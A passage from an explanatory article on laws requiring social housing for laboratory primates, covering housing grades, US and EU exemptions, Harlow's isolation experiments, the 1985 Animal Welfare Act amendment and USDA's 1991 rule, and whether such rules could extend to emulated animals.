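# Mandatory social housing for laboratory primates and other social animals, and its application to emulated animals

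## What social housing rules and emulated animals are

Social housing rules are laws and professional guidelines that require laboratories to house social animals with companions. Most debate about them concerns monkeys and apes. Since 1985, American law has required laboratories to promote the psychological well-being of their primates. A 2010 European law goes further and requires companions for every laboratory animal that is not naturally solitary. Both allow a laboratory to keep an animal alone for accepted reasons, including scientific need.

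An emulated animal would be software that reproduces one particular animal's nervous system closely enough to behave as that animal does, in a real or virtual body. As of late 2025, nobody had built one of a mammal. Some researchers think such software might be able to suffer. If it can, somebody will have to decide what social contact it should have.

### The grades of housing

When an adult rhesus macaque leaves quarantine in an American laboratory, its keeper must decide where to house it. The options range from keeping it alone to placing it permanently in a group. Rhesus macaques live in troops in the wild, and they are the most common primates in research. *Evaluating Behavioral Management Practices for Laboratory Nonhuman Primates* (2026), a survey of 49 facilities in the United States and Europe, counted 30,332 of them among 50,842 primates.

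| Grade | What the macaque has | Social housing? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation housing | A cage to itself, with no sight or smell of another monkey | No |
| Single housing | A cage to itself, usually within sight, hearing and smell of others | No |
| Protected contact | A neighbour it can touch through bars or mesh that neither can pass | No |
| Part-time pairing | A companion in the same space for part of the day or week | No |
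| Full-time pairing | One companion in the same space all the time | Yes |
| Group housing | Several companions, indoors or outdoors | Yes |

The last column follows the 2026 survey, which treats protected contact and part-time pairing as forms of single housing. That reading comes from the National Research Council's *Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2011), the manual that American laboratories and their accreditors use. In the *Guide*, social housing of primates means compatible pairs or larger groups, and touch through a barrier is something to offer an animal that lives alone.

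European law has the same structure. Annex III of the 2010 directive on laboratory animals makes stable groups of compatible animals the norm. Where it allows single housing, the laboratory must maintain "visual, auditory, olfactory and/or tactile contact". A macaque that grooms its neighbour through mesh therefore still counts as singly housed, but the laboratory has met this requirement. Because of the "and/or", it seems to be enough that the macaque can hear the others.

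The American regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Environment enhancement to promote psychological well-being* (2014), does not define social housing. It requires each laboratory to have a plan that addresses the social needs of species known to live in groups in nature. The only amount of contact it specifies is that a primate caged alone must be able to see and hear others of its own or a compatible species, unless the veterinarian finds that this would endanger it. Sight and sound are thus the regulation's social minimum, meaning the least social contact that a rule requires for a species. Routine isolation falls below this minimum. The regulation does not itself require a cage-mate, so any stronger duty has to come from the "currently accepted professional standards" that the plan must also follow.

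These classifications do not measure a monkey's welfare. Earlier research cited in the 2026 survey found that rhesus macaques benefit less from protected contact than from full contact, but found no such difference in long-tailed macaques.

### Engineering standards and performance standards

Housing rules for laboratory animals can be written as engineering standards, which set a measurable input such as cage size, or as performance standards, which set an outcome and let the facility decide how to achieve it.

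The European annex gives a clear example of an engineering standard. An enclosure for macaques aged three or over must have at least 2 square metres of floor and 3.6 cubic metres of volume, and must be at least 1.8 metres high. An enclosure of that size may hold two animals. An inspector can check these dimensions with a tape measure. The figures also make systems easy to compare. For an 8-kilogram monkey, the *Guide* recommends at least 0.4 square metres of floor and a height of 76 centimetres. Two such monkeys would get about 0.6 cubic metres between them, a sixth of the European volume.

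The American regulation is an example of a performance standard. Laboratories must "develop, document, and follow" a plan adequate to promote the psychological well-being of their primates, but each laboratory writes its own, so two laboratories can comply with rather different plans. One example is the *Environmental Enhancement Plan* (2025) of the Southwest National Primate Research Center, a research institute in Texas. The centre employs a dedicated behavioural staff, and its main aim is an environment that encourages behaviour typical of the species, such as appropriate social interactions and locomotion.

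The National Research Council says that engineering standards make compliance relatively easy to judge but are poor at accommodating unusual circumstances. Performance standards can take account of the species, the individual animal's history and the aims of the research, but they work only if somebody defines the outcome clearly and then monitors it. Patricia Turner, a professor of laboratory animal science, spoke about the 2011 *Guide* at the workshop that led to the National Academies' *Design, Implementation, Monitoring, and Sharing of Performance Standards for Laboratory Animal Use* (2015). She said that institutions had written to the committee responsible for the *Guide* asking it to "just tell me what to do", and that some had fallen back on engineering standards because a fixed number was easier to follow.

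Social housing does not fit neatly under either heading. The European annex allows a dog to be kept alone for at most 4 hours at a time and a cat for at most 24, though a persistently aggressive cat may live alone if the laboratory can find it no compatible companion. Measuring the time spent alone settles most of these cases. For macaques, the annex sets no time limit and allows single housing only "in exceptional circumstances", so someone has to judge which circumstances are exceptional.

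Deciding whether animals are "compatible" also takes judgement. A rule that only counted companions would give keepers a reason to leave two badly matched macaques in one cage, and the National Research Council warns that housing incompatible animals together can cause chronic stress, injury and even death.

In the *Guide*, social housing is a "should", meaning a strong recommendation that circumstances may override. Turner observed that many institutions had since made it a "must" in their own standards.

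### Exemptions

An exemption is permission to depart from the social minimum for scientific, veterinary or behavioural reasons. The three regions in the 2026 survey (the European Union, Britain and the United States) all allow exemptions for these kinds of reasons, but not for lack of space or staff.

In the United States, the attending veterinarian may exempt the macaque from the laboratory's plan for the sake of its health or well-being. The veterinarian must record the reason and, unless the condition is permanent, review it at least every 30 days. The animal care committee, which reviews the institution's animal experiments, may also exempt the macaque for scientific reasons set out in the research proposal. It must review that decision at least once a year.

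If a macaque is housed alone while it recovers from an illness, the veterinarian must review that decision every month. If it is housed alone for an experiment, eleven months can pass before the regulation requires anyone to check whether the experiment still calls for it. The *Guide* is stricter in principle, since single housing of a social species should be the exception and last no longer than necessary. Both the committee and the veterinarian should review it regularly, but the *Guide* doesn't set an interval.

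The regulation also lets a laboratory write exceptions into the plan from the start. A primate that is vicious, overly aggressive, or debilitated by age or illness should live separately. One with a contagious disease must stay apart from the healthy animals in the colony.

In Europe the directive lets member states allow exemptions for scientific, animal-welfare or animal-health reasons. Its annex requires that single housing last no longer than necessary and that the animal keep some sensory contact with others.

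The institution that wants the exemption does much of the checking itself. The National Research Council describes the American system as self-regulation combined with regulatory oversight. Outside oversight relies mainly on records, and officials of the Department of Agriculture, and of any federal agency that funds the work, may ask to see every exemption. Many laboratories also volunteer for accreditation. AAALAC International's *Guidance Statements*, updated in June 2026, require the committee to document its reasons for any departure from the standards and to approve it, with continued monitoring of the result. Members with a conflict of interest must stay out of the decision. These precautions are sensible, but colleagues of the scientist who asked for the exemption still make the first judgement.

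The social housing duty does not apply to naturally solitary species, whose adults normally live alone except when mating or rearing young, so these species need no exemption. The European annex explicitly excludes them, and the American regulation covers only species that live in groups in nature. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2024/1262* (2024) extends this approach to octopuses and their relatives from 4 December 2026, requiring housing that suits the species' group-living or solitary habits.

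### What an emulated animal would be

To create an emulation, researchers would scan a particular brain in detail, build a software model of its physiology, and run the model so that its internal causal structure is essentially that of the original. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes this description from Anders Sandberg, who wrote the field's 2008 roadmap with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons and follow an accurate map of the connections between them, known as a connectome. It must also distinguish types of cell, represent each neuron at least as a simple unit that fires, and run on the timescale at which real neurons fire. The report's threshold for a whole brain is 90 per cent of its neurons,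 although the web edition gives 95. The emulation would also need a robotic or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out its movements. In September 2025 no model scored highly on every dimension the report rated, and meaningful progress extended only to small animals such as roundworms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish, which is far short of emulating a macaque.

An ordinary simulation has an easier task than an emulation, because it has to match only a system's outputs, not their internal causes. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a programmer could script a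 virtual macaque to rock back and forth whenever it is alone, and a language model could draw on what people have written to produce a moving first-person account of a lonely monkey. If an emulated macaque rocked, it would do so because the software was running a copy of the circuits that make the living animal rock. The difference also matters for company, since the cheapest cage-mate for an emulated macaque would be a scripted companion, a simulated animal that behaves like a companion but is not an emulation.

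Sandberg told Gizmodo that it is difficult to know whether software can suffer, and that it might be best to assume that an emulation has the same mental processes as its original. His paper *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) accordingly proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum is more sceptical. As Chomanski reports his argument, consciousness may depend on the specific hardware of the brain, such as the way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical form. If so, a model that copied only neurons and their connections would be too coarse to have any experience. Nobody can test either view at present, so any question about housing has to be conditional: if an emulated macaque could suffer from being alone, would the rules that now cover living macaques be a usable model for protecting it?

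Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis: one party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. A macaque caged alone meets all three conditions for company, and so would an emulated macaque on somebody's server. The emulation would be worse off in other respects, since anybody with access to the system could alter or erase it. Social housing rules are relevant because they restrict the keeper's freedom to withhold company, though they don't remove her power. They require her to give a reason and somebody else to review it.

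That part of the rules might carry over to software with little change, but a minimum of 3.6 cubic metres has no obvious meaning for an emulation. The rules would not cover emulations as they stand, because the National Research Council defines a laboratory animal as a living vertebrate produced or used for research, teaching or testing. The *Guide* mentions computer programs only as an example of what can replace an animal. Under that definition, a laboratory that replaced its macaque with an emulation would have one fewer animal and no housing duty left to meet.

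## 1950s to 1970s: what isolation did to monkeys

The best-known evidence that monkeys need company comes from Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin who raised infant rhesus macaques without it. The work began partly by accident. To create a disease-free breeding colony, his staff took infants from their mothers at birth and housed each one alone in a bare wire cage. The animals grew up but did not breed. One summer the staff put 15 of the oldest males and 15 of the oldest females together on an island at the Madison zoo, hoping that company would help, but saw no normal mating.

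Later the laboratory's researchers tried to make infant monkeys mentally ill, using artificial mothers that shook them or blasted them with air, and thought they had failed. John Bowlby, a British psychiatrist who studied children's ties to their mothers, visited and toured the ordinary cages. He asked why they were trying to produce disturbed monkeys when they already had more than anyone had ever seen.

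### Partial and total isolation

Harlow called the wire-cage condition partial social isolation. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, a 2017 review, defines partial isolation as rearing in which an infant can see, hear and smell other monkeys but cannot touch them, and total isolation as rearing with no contact of any kind. Partial isolation is thus single housing from birth, and total isolation is isolation housing from birth. For total isolation, the Wisconsin staff put infants into closed chambers a few hours after birth. *Total social isolation in monkeys* (Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow, 1965) reported on the chamber work.

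Even partial isolation, after several years, left some monkeys standing at the front of the cage and staring at nothing. One arm would slowly rise, the fist clenched, and the monkey would jump in fright when it noticed. Others attacked themselves, and under unusual stress a few tore their arms and legs to the bone.

This condition matters more for housing rules than the chamber does, because it meets the American regulation's minimum requirement that monkeys be able to see and hear other primates. The National Research Council's *The Psychological Well-Being of Nonhuman Primates* (1998) acknowledges that such contact does not always prevent abnormal behaviour, even when the animals can also smell their neighbours and touch them through the cage wall.

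### Three, six and twelve months

The chamber experiments compared infants isolated for 3, 6 or 12 months. Those isolated for 3 months emerged in a state of shock. One or two stopped eating and died, but the rest were playing normally with other monkeys within about a month. In *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates*, McKinney, Suomi and Harlow (1975) describe the disturbance after three months as only transient.

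Six months of isolation did far more damage. G. L. Rowland, a doctoral student, put pairs of 6-month isolates in a playroom with pairs of socially competent monkeys of the same age every day for eight months. *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) reports that the isolates explored objects, approached and touched others, and played less than the other monkeys did. They spent much of their time in rigid, passive postures, and the normal monkeys often attacked them without provocation. From about the fifth month the isolates began to play, but only with each other. Harlow and Suomi give the size of this group only as "several pairs".

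The 12-month isolates showed no such recovery, but Harlow's group had to stop testing them after ten weeks because the normal monkeys were mauling them and they could not defend themselves. The 6-month isolates had taken five months to begin recovering, so a ten-week test could hardly have detected a similar recovery. The experiments show that monkeys isolated for longer were worse off on release, but are less informative about whether the harm after a year was permanent.

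Monkeys isolated in the chamber for six months or more spent most of their time clasping themselves, rocking, huddling and sucking on their own bodies. Once mature, they also misjudged other monkeys. McKinney and colleagues note that they would attack newborns, which normal monkeys rarely do, or pick fights with dominant adult males. McGill University's *History Module* describes the isolates as physically healthy when they rejoined other monkeys, but *Early social deprivation in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys deprived of company early in life were more likely to die early, especially males, even though all the animals lived in identical conditions afterwards.

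### Recovery with younger monkeys

Rowland's playroom had given the isolates company, but it was company that attacked them. Harlow and Suomi looked at what gentler contact could do.

Some isolates' own infants partly rehabilitated them. Females raised without mothers would not mate willingly, so the laboratory impregnated several using a restraint that Harlow called a "rape rack". Most ignored or abused their first babies, and several killed them. The surviving babies kept climbing back onto their mothers. From the fourth month, those that finally reached the breast received less punishment and more nursing than the babies of normal mothers. The mothers who came to accept their first babies in this way treated later ones adequately or well, though their sexual behaviour did not recover.

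Four other monkeys isolated for six months got heated, cloth-covered dummies. Within days they were clinging to the dummies, and they rocked and huddled less. After two weeks the staff housed them in pairs, and they started to play almost at once, but clumsily. Six months later they had hardly improved. Harlow and Suomi argue that this was because a dummy can get a monkey used to contact but cannot teach it anything else, and the monkeys had only each other to learn from.

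They therefore wanted a companion that would cling without attacking and whose own play was still developing. A normal macaque of three or four months fits that description. Their main experiment paired four six-month-old male isolates with four three-month-old females, whom they called therapists.

All eight monkeys lived in separate quarters of two four-part cages. After two weeks of baseline observation, each isolate spent two hours a day, three days a week, with the therapist next door. A month later the staff began bringing two isolates and two therapists together in the playroom, and over the next 20 weeks these sessions gradually replaced the ones in the cage.

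At first the isolates huddled in a corner and the therapists clung to them. In the home cage, the isolates were clinging back within a week, and within two weeks they were returning the therapists' attempts to play. By the fourth month, rocking and repetitive movements had fallen to near-normal levels. At a year old, the isolates explored, moved about and played about as much as the therapists. The two groups had met only in sessions of a couple of hours and had never shared a cage full-time.

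This result overturned the belief that six months of isolation did permanent damage, but it comes from only four animals. Harlow and Suomi describe no untreated control group, so the evidence that therapy caused the recovery is a comparison with earlier isolates, which had done badly. The therapist monkeys were also a low standard for normal behavior, because they too had lost their mothers at birth and had grown up with cloth dummies and two hours of play a day. The experiment followed the isolates only to about their first birthday, so it could not show whether they would mate or raise young.

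Harlow and Suomi were short of animals, so every isolate was male and every therapist female. This weakness turned out to be useful, because young male macaques play by wrestling, while females mostly chase. By the end the isolates were wrestling, which they could not have learned simply by copying their therapists.

Company helped isolated monkeys, and so did the antipsychotic drug chlorpromazine. McKinney and colleagues gave it to four monkeys that had spent their first year in partial isolation and had also been through other traumatic experiences. Within eight weeks the monkeys clasped and mouthed themselves much less, and some began to play a little. The researchers could not tell whether the drug had treated a disorder or just made the animals less afraid of each other.

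### From infants to adults

An adult macaque that leaves quarantine for a single cage is in a very different position from Harlow's infants. McKinney and colleagues found isolation most harmful when it was total, began at birth and lasted at least six months, and less harmful or less lasting when any of these conditions was not met. The caged adult may live alone for years, but it can usually see and hear its neighbours and may have grown up in a group, so only the condition on duration is likely to be met.

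Older monkeys also reacted to isolation, though not with the full syndrome seen in infants. A lecture slide from Columbia University says that isolation after 18 months of age "did not have such consequences", which is fair if it means the full syndrome. McKinney and colleagues confined three-year-old monkeys for up to 80 days in a "vertical chamber", a steel trough with sloping sides that kept them from seeing or touching other monkeys. When they came out, they moved about less and clung to each other like much younger animals. The researchers did not know how much of this was due to being alone and how much to the trough, which also restricted movement.

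More relevant evidence, from ordinary cages, came much later. *Depressive-like behavioral response of adult male rhesus monkeys during routine animal husbandry* (2014) followed adult males as they moved from outdoor groups to individual indoor cages. They behaved as if depressed throughout the two weeks of observation. *Recognising depression in non-human primates*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment that moved 24 macaques from outdoor groups into cages for two periods of eight days, 12 of them alone and 12 with a familiar partner. In the second period the solitary monkeys hunched more and moved less than the paired ones. The review counts at most two signs of depression, lasting under two weeks, which is too little for a diagnosis and much milder than what Harlow saw.

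Eight days may be too short. The National Research Council reports that some monkeys that behaved normally in groups begin to wound themselves after a long time in individual cages, although nobody has established how long this takes. Self-biting is reported most often in adult male macaques that live alone, and it is hard to treat once firmly established. The council thinks long periods of single housing probably contribute, but says the causes are poorly understood.

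Missakian (1972), in *Effects of adult social experience on patterns of reproductive activity*, studied three severely disturbed adult males that had grown up deprived of company and lived in single cages. After they joined a group, two paced and attacked themselves less. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that company can still help an animal long after infancy. Researchers began testing this properly in the 1980s by pairing caged adults and trying substitutes for companions.

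Harlow's experiments therefore very strongly support a rule against raising infant macaques alone. They support a rule about adults only indirectly, by showing how much of a macaque's ordinary behaviour depends on having company as it grows up. A committee can't use them to estimate how much harm six months alone in a cage would do to a group-reared adult.

### Why laboratories caged monkeys alone

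Single caging was ordinary practice in these decades. The firmest figure comes from a later survey of North American institutions, cited in *Social Housing of Previously Single-Caged Macaques* (Reinhardt, Liss and Stevens, 1995). It found that in 1994, on average, only 38 per cent of the common laboratory macaques had suitable social housing. A federal rule had required laboratories to address primates' social needs since 1991, so the share in the 1960s was probably no higher. The paper also quotes primatologists who in 1983 still called single housing the accepted practice, and who thought it completely unjustified in all but some specialised cases. A contributor to the Animal Welfare Institute's *Comfortable Quarters* (2015) recalls years of visits to laboratories where social species, including all primates except breeding animals, lived alone in small cages with only a feeder and a waterer.

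Laboratories had practical reasons for housing monkeys alone. Staff could sanitise an individual cage completely, and the National Research Council credits proper sanitation with virtually eliminating several diseases that had been endemic in colonies, including salmonellosis. Monkeys in separate cages could not wound each other or take each other's food. Researchers could draw blood from one animal without having to catch it in a group. Many laboratories also saw anything added to the cage as an expense and an uncontrolled variable that might spoil their results.

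The concern about fighting was reasonable, since unfamiliar adult macaques sometimes kill each other. The concern about uncontrolled variables was weaker. Harlow's own colony had shown that a bare cage could profoundly alter a monkey's behaviour, so caging every animal alone made conditions uniform but did not ensure normal behaviour.

### Criticism and defence of the experiments

Critics object to the suffering these experiments caused and to how little they taught. PETA's *Sanitizing Sadism* describes the artificial mothers in detail, including one that drove brass spikes into the infant clinging to it, and argues that the experiments revealed nothing new about human beings. The *Maternal Deprivation Report* from AAVS, an American group opposed to animal experiments, covers more than 250 such studies. It dismisses most of those that followed Harlow's original work as "parametric tinkering",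 meaning small variations on a known result, and finds few direct uses for the research in treating patients. According to the 2017 review of early rearing, ethical rules would most likely forbid the extreme procedures today.

Harlow's defenders usually say that he corrected a harmful mistake. In the 1950s many researchers believed that an infant needed its mother only for food, and that too much affection would hold it back. In *Love in Infant Monkeys* (1959), Harlow described frightening infant monkeys with a mechanical teddy bear that beat a drum. The infants ran to a cloth-covered dummy for comfort, even if a bare wire dummy had fed them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harlow's Classic Studies Revealed the Importance of Maternal Contact* credits this work with groundbreaking evidence that touch and attachment matter in their own right.

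That is a good defence of the experiments with dummies, but a weaker one of keeping monkeys in a steel box for a year. The chambers were meant to model human mental illness, but in 1975 McKinney and colleagues still could not say which illness. The recovery experiments have had a use that Harlow did not plan. Reinhardt and colleagues, writing for the Animal Welfare Institute, cited Harlow and Suomi's therapist monkeys as evidence that a companion can help a disturbed animal, in arguing that laboratories should stop caging macaques alone.

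## 1981 to 1991: how American law came to cover primates' psychological well-being

In September 1981, somebody told police that a research facility in Silver Spring, Maryland, was mistreating its monkeys. Police arrested a researcher and his animal caretaker on charges involving 17 animals. The next month a subcommittee of the House of Representatives held two days of hearings on how laboratories treated animals, with witnesses from federal agencies, animal welfare societies and research institutions.

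Senator Bob Dole held more hearings in 1983, and George Brown, a congressman from California, held his own in 1984. The testimony became the main basis for a bill the two men sponsored, the Improved Standards for Laboratory Animals Act. This account comes from Brown's remarks for a 1996 symposium, whose proceedings the Animal Welfare Information Center published.

Congress first regulated laboratories that used primates in 1966, according to *The Animal Welfare Act*, a legislative history from the Department of Agriculture (USDA). The complaint in the early 1980s was that USDA enforced its standards badly. Brown recalled that the Reagan administration had repeatedly tried to eliminate the enforcement budget. His account of the case and the hearings covers neglect and weak enforcement but doesn't mention monkeys living alone.

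### The 1985 amendment

Congress passed the bill as part of a farm act, which became law on 23 December 1985. One clause required the Secretary of Agriculture to set standards for "a physical environment adequate to promote the psychological well-being of primates". The symposium's organisers credited John Melcher, a senator and veterinarian, with this clause and with a requirement that dogs get exercise.

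The clause doesn't mention companions. A "physical environment" sounds like a cage and its contents, and the members of Congress who negotiated the final text seem to have understood it that way. Their *1985 Amendments House Conference Report 99-447* (1985) explained that the standards should provide "adequate space equipped with devices for exercise" suited to a primate's natural instincts and habits. A large cage with a swing would meet that description even if it held only one monkey.

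"Psychological well-being" is a much broader term than "physical environment". By 1985, the isolation experiments had given anyone interpreting it good reason to consider companionship. USDA therefore had to decide what requirements for monkeys' social lives it could base on a phrase about the physical environment.

The same negotiators added protections for scientists. Except where the Act provided otherwise, USDA could not make rules about how scientists designed or carried out "actual research", and each research facility decided what counted as actual research. Inspectors could not interrupt an experiment. The facility had to show at inspections, and report at least once a year, that it was following the Act.

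These limits are the source of the scientific exemption. Suppose a researcher plans to house a macaque alone for six months so she can measure everything it eats. If USDA ordered her to give the macaque a cage-mate, the department would be changing her experiment. USDA concluded in *Animal Welfare; Standards* (1991), which contains the final rule and the department's explanation of it, that none of its standards could interfere with research under an approved protocol. Some members of the public complained that researchers could then isolate animals merely by claiming they needed to. USDA replied that it had no authority to interfere.

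That reply is only partly convincing. The statute did not stop USDA from requiring scientists to justify an exemption in writing and get the animal care committee's approval, and the rule requires both. A very large number of commenters wanted USDA to allow an exemption only if the laboratory documented that social housing was interfering with the research. USDA declined, pointing to the existing procedure. The statute may have allowed such a requirement, since USDA could ask for evidence without designing the experiment. But someone would have had to decide whether the evidence was good enough, and Congress had been reluctant to give federal officials that kind of decision.

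### Two proposals and a final rule

USDA took more than five years to turn the clause into a regulation. Its first proposal on primate housing, in March 1989, set specific requirements for social grouping and exercise. It drew 10,686 comments, most of them on the sections about dogs, cats and primates. In August 1990 USDA published a revised proposal that replaced the specific requirements with a plan written by each facility. The revised proposal drew 11,932 comments: 10,051 from the general public, 1,372 from the research community and 509 from dealers and exhibitors. The final rule of 15 February 1991 kept the plan.

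Cost was one of the main objections to the 1989 version. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association told USDA that its members would have to spend $263 million on buildings and equipment and $82 million a year on running costs. The headline of a report in the trade publication Pink Sheet, *Animal Welfare Act Revisions Would Cost PMA Members Alone $345 Mil*, combines the two figures. That total was 62 per cent of USDA's estimate for all 1,293 research facilities in the country, although the association's members ran only 5 per cent of them. The association concluded that the federal estimate was several times too low.

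The association had an obvious interest in a high figure. More importantly, the figure covered the whole package of new rules, so it is little help in estimating the cost of giving monkeys companions. Many of the association's complaints were about other things, especially the power of animal care committees to review research in advance and stop it. It expected the resulting delays to cost a further $100 million or more.

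USDA's own estimates, which also covered dogs, cats and primates together, put the total discounted cost of the 1989 proposal at $1.75 billion and that of the final rule at $408 million. The final figure consisted of about $144 million in capital spending and $26 million a year in running costs, and research facilities would bear most of both. USDA said it could not properly value the benefits in money, and it preferred the flexible standards because they were the cheapest way to meet its legal duty. Comparing costs alone will nearly always favour the looser rule, because it leaves out whatever the animals gain from the stricter one.

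USDA also faced political pressure. Richard Crawford, who had worked on its animal care staff, told the Animal Welfare Information Center symposium that the White House and its budget office "came down on the Department" for publishing engineering standards and demanded performance standards instead. Members of Congress disagreed about what they had meant in 1985. Some wrote to the budget office asking for specific standards. In a later report on agricultural spending, congressional negotiators told USDA to use performance standards as long as these did not undermine a minimum level of care or make the Act harder to enforce.

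USDA gave a different reason for the change. Primates range from marmosets weighing a few ounces to gorillas weighing hundreds of pounds, and the department argued that a single set of detailed rules for more than 240 species might harm some of them. This is a reasonable argument against requiring the same social group for every primate, but a weaker one against any specific social requirement, because the same rule sets minimum cage sizes for all those species by sorting them into six weight groups. Companionship does depend more on the individual animal than floor space does, since two macaques of the same weight can use the same size of cage and still be unable to live together.

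### What USDA thought about companions

Some commenters objected to social housing itself, saying it would spread disease, cause fights, endanger handlers and require more staff. A few claimed that keeping a primate caged for life was good for its welfare. One thought single housing was appropriate for any experiment of up to 12 months.

USDA rejected most of this. It knew of no data showing that housing a primate alone for a year was harmless, and it said that keeping primates singly without addressing their social needs would break the new rule. It thought group housing promoted psychological well-being more reliably than single housing, which produced significantly more stereotyped behaviour, such as repetitive pacing. It also thought that needing some extra staff was not unreasonable.

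When commenters argued that social housing should not be mandatory, USDA answered that the rule did not specifically call for it. The department expected group housing to be the best method in most cases, but it said so only in its explanation of the regulation. It wrote that "exactly how the animals' social needs are met" mattered less than meeting them. Novak and Suomi (1991), in *Social interaction in nonhuman primates*, read the new rules as recommending companions whenever the research allowed. This matches what USDA hoped for, but the regulation itself is weaker.

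Critics also accused USDA of illegally handing its job to the laboratories it was supposed to regulate. The department replied that it had set the standards and that facilities would only choose procedures for meeting them. This distinction is clear for cage size, because an inspector can check a cage against a required minimum, but the regulation doesn't specify how much company is enough to meet an animal's social needs. Later court cases and petitions challenged this weakness.

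USDA also declined to approve plans in advance. Its inspectors would read them at the facility, look at the animals and check the records of exemptions. Many commenters doubted that the department had enough inspectors, but it was confident that it could manage. Laboratories had until 14 August 1991 to put their plans into effect and until February 1994 to meet the new cage sizes. Clemmitt's *Labs Scurry To Meet Animal Care Mandate* described them rushing to meet the first deadline.

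### Section 3.81, clause by clause

The regulation on psychological well-being is section 3.81 of title 9 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It belongs to USDA's *Specifications for the Humane Handling, Care, Treatment, and Transportation of Nonhuman Primates* (1967), which the department has amended many times. The section opens with a general duty to write and follow a plan. Clauses (a) to (d) list what the plan must address, and clause (e) sets out the exemptions.

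Section 3.81(a) requires "specific provisions" for the social needs of species known to live in groups in nature. The requirement depends on how the species lives, so a rhesus macaque that has spent its whole life alone is still covered. The rest of the section applies to solitary species too.

The clause also lists aggression, debility and contagious disease as grounds for separating an animal. If an infection may have reached a whole group, the laboratory can keep the group together during diagnosis and treatment. Staff must judge whether animals are compatible by observing their behavior as well as following professional practice. The clause sets no schedule for reviewing a separation, so a macaque that has fought with one partner could stay alone for a long time without the clause itself requiring anyone to try another.

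Clause (a) also requires that primates living alone be able to see and hear other primates. Some commenters thought this requirement unnecessary because accepted professional standards already covered it. USDA kept it as a minimum for every facility.

Clause (b), on enrichment, requires the cage to give the animal ways to behave as its species normally does. Examples include perches, swings, mirrors, objects to handle, food that takes work to find, and contact with a familiar person. Because social needs have a separate clause, a laboratory should not be able to satisfy that clause by adding an object such as a swing.

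Clause (c) covers primates that need special attention: infants and young juveniles, those that show psychological distress, those used in experiments that restrict their activity, those that live alone and cannot see and hear others, and great apes over 50 kilograms. USDA cited extra individual care for a distressed animal as one example of special attention. It refused to replace "distress" with "pathology" because it wanted laboratories to address even temporary disturbances.

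An adult macaque that lives alone but can see and hear others is not on this list. It qualifies only for another reason, such as visible distress, and in that case the clause applies after harm has already begun to show.

Under clause (d), a laboratory may keep a primate in a restraint device only for health reasons or for approved research, and for as short a time as possible. An animal restrained for more than 12 hours must have at least one continuous hour of free movement a day, unless the research requires continuous restraint. A few commenters asked for this hour to include contact with another monkey, but USDA made no change.

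Clause (e) first allows a veterinarian to grant medical exemptions, but only for individual animals. USDA expressly ruled out blanket exemptions for groups of animals or for conditions such as old age. It kept the 30-day review of exemptions because medical conditions often change quickly.

The animal care committee can exempt a primate from some or all of the plan for scientific reasons. Several commenters wanted the committee to review these exemptions every 30 days instead of once a year. USDA refused, saying that scientific reasons change more slowly than medical ones.

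A monkey's condition can change as fast during an experiment as during an illness, even if the reasons for housing it alone may not. If a macaque starts biting itself in the second month of a year-long study, the scientific case for housing it alone may be as strong as before, but the harm to the animal has grown. The special attention clause would normally apply then, but it is part of the plan, and the committee can exempt an animal from the whole plan. The laboratory would still owe the macaque adequate veterinary care, so somebody should notice the wounds, but section 3.81 would not require the committee to reconsider its decision before the year ended.

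The facility must record every exemption from the plan. Research institutions had worried that if USDA took copies of these records, competitors or violent activists could obtain them under freedom of information law. USDA said inspectors would normally read the records on site and remove them only for enforcement. It also saw no need for laboratories to log the time that primates spent in exercise or social contact. Inspectors can therefore see which animals are exempt, but not necessarily how much social contact the others get.

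### The exercise rule for dogs

USDA wrote the rule on exercise for dogs at the same time and gave it much the same structure.

| | Primates | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| What Congress asked for | A physical environment that promotes psychological well-being | Exercise |
| What the facility writes | A plan directed by the veterinarian | A plan approved by the veterinarian |
| Measurable trigger for extra provision | None for social contact | Living alone in less than twice the minimum floor space |
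| Animal cut off from its own kind | "Special attention" | Physical contact with a person at least daily |
| Review of veterinary exemption | Every 30 days, unless permanent | Every 30 days, unless permanent |
| Review of scientific exemption | At least yearly | At least yearly |

Whether a laboratory must exercise a dog depends on the dog's floor space and whether it lives alone. The minimum floor space in square feet is the dog's length in inches plus six, squared, and divided by 144. A dog measuring 30 inches from its nose to the base of its tail therefore needs 9 square feet (0.84 square metres). If it lives alone in less than twice that, 18 square feet, the laboratory must give it regular opportunities to exercise. The laboratory need not provide extra exercise for two such dogs that live together in 18 square feet, because USDA considered group housing one of the most effective ways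 to keep dogs active.

This gives a laboratory a practical reason to house dogs together, since the space it must give a single dog to avoid the exercise duty can house two. The primate rule contains no such incentive. A macaque living alone needs only its individual floor area, and two in one cage need the sum of theirs.

USDA also left much of the decision about dogs' exercise to the facility. A very large number of commenters wanted every dog let out for half an hour to an hour each day, but the rule lets the veterinarian decide the frequency, method and duration, with the committee's approval at research facilities. Facilities can't use treadmills, carousels or swimming to meet the requirement, because Congress wanted dogs to have the opportunity to exercise without being forced.

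USDA was also firmer about what seeing other animals could replace. One commenter suggested that a dog living alone had enough exercise if it could see other dogs. USDA agreed only if the dog also had twice the minimum space. It did not accept either seeing other dogs or touching muzzles between runs as a substitute for the contact that group housing provides.

The 1990 proposal would have required socialisation as well as exercise for dogs. Commenters pointed out that the 1985 amendment contained nothing about socialising dogs, and USDA removed the references to it. A commenter made a similar objection to the social clause for primates, but the department kept the clause. It said that primates were generally social animals and that their psychological well-being could not be promoted without addressing their social needs.

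## 1991 to 2026: court cases and petitions over the American rule

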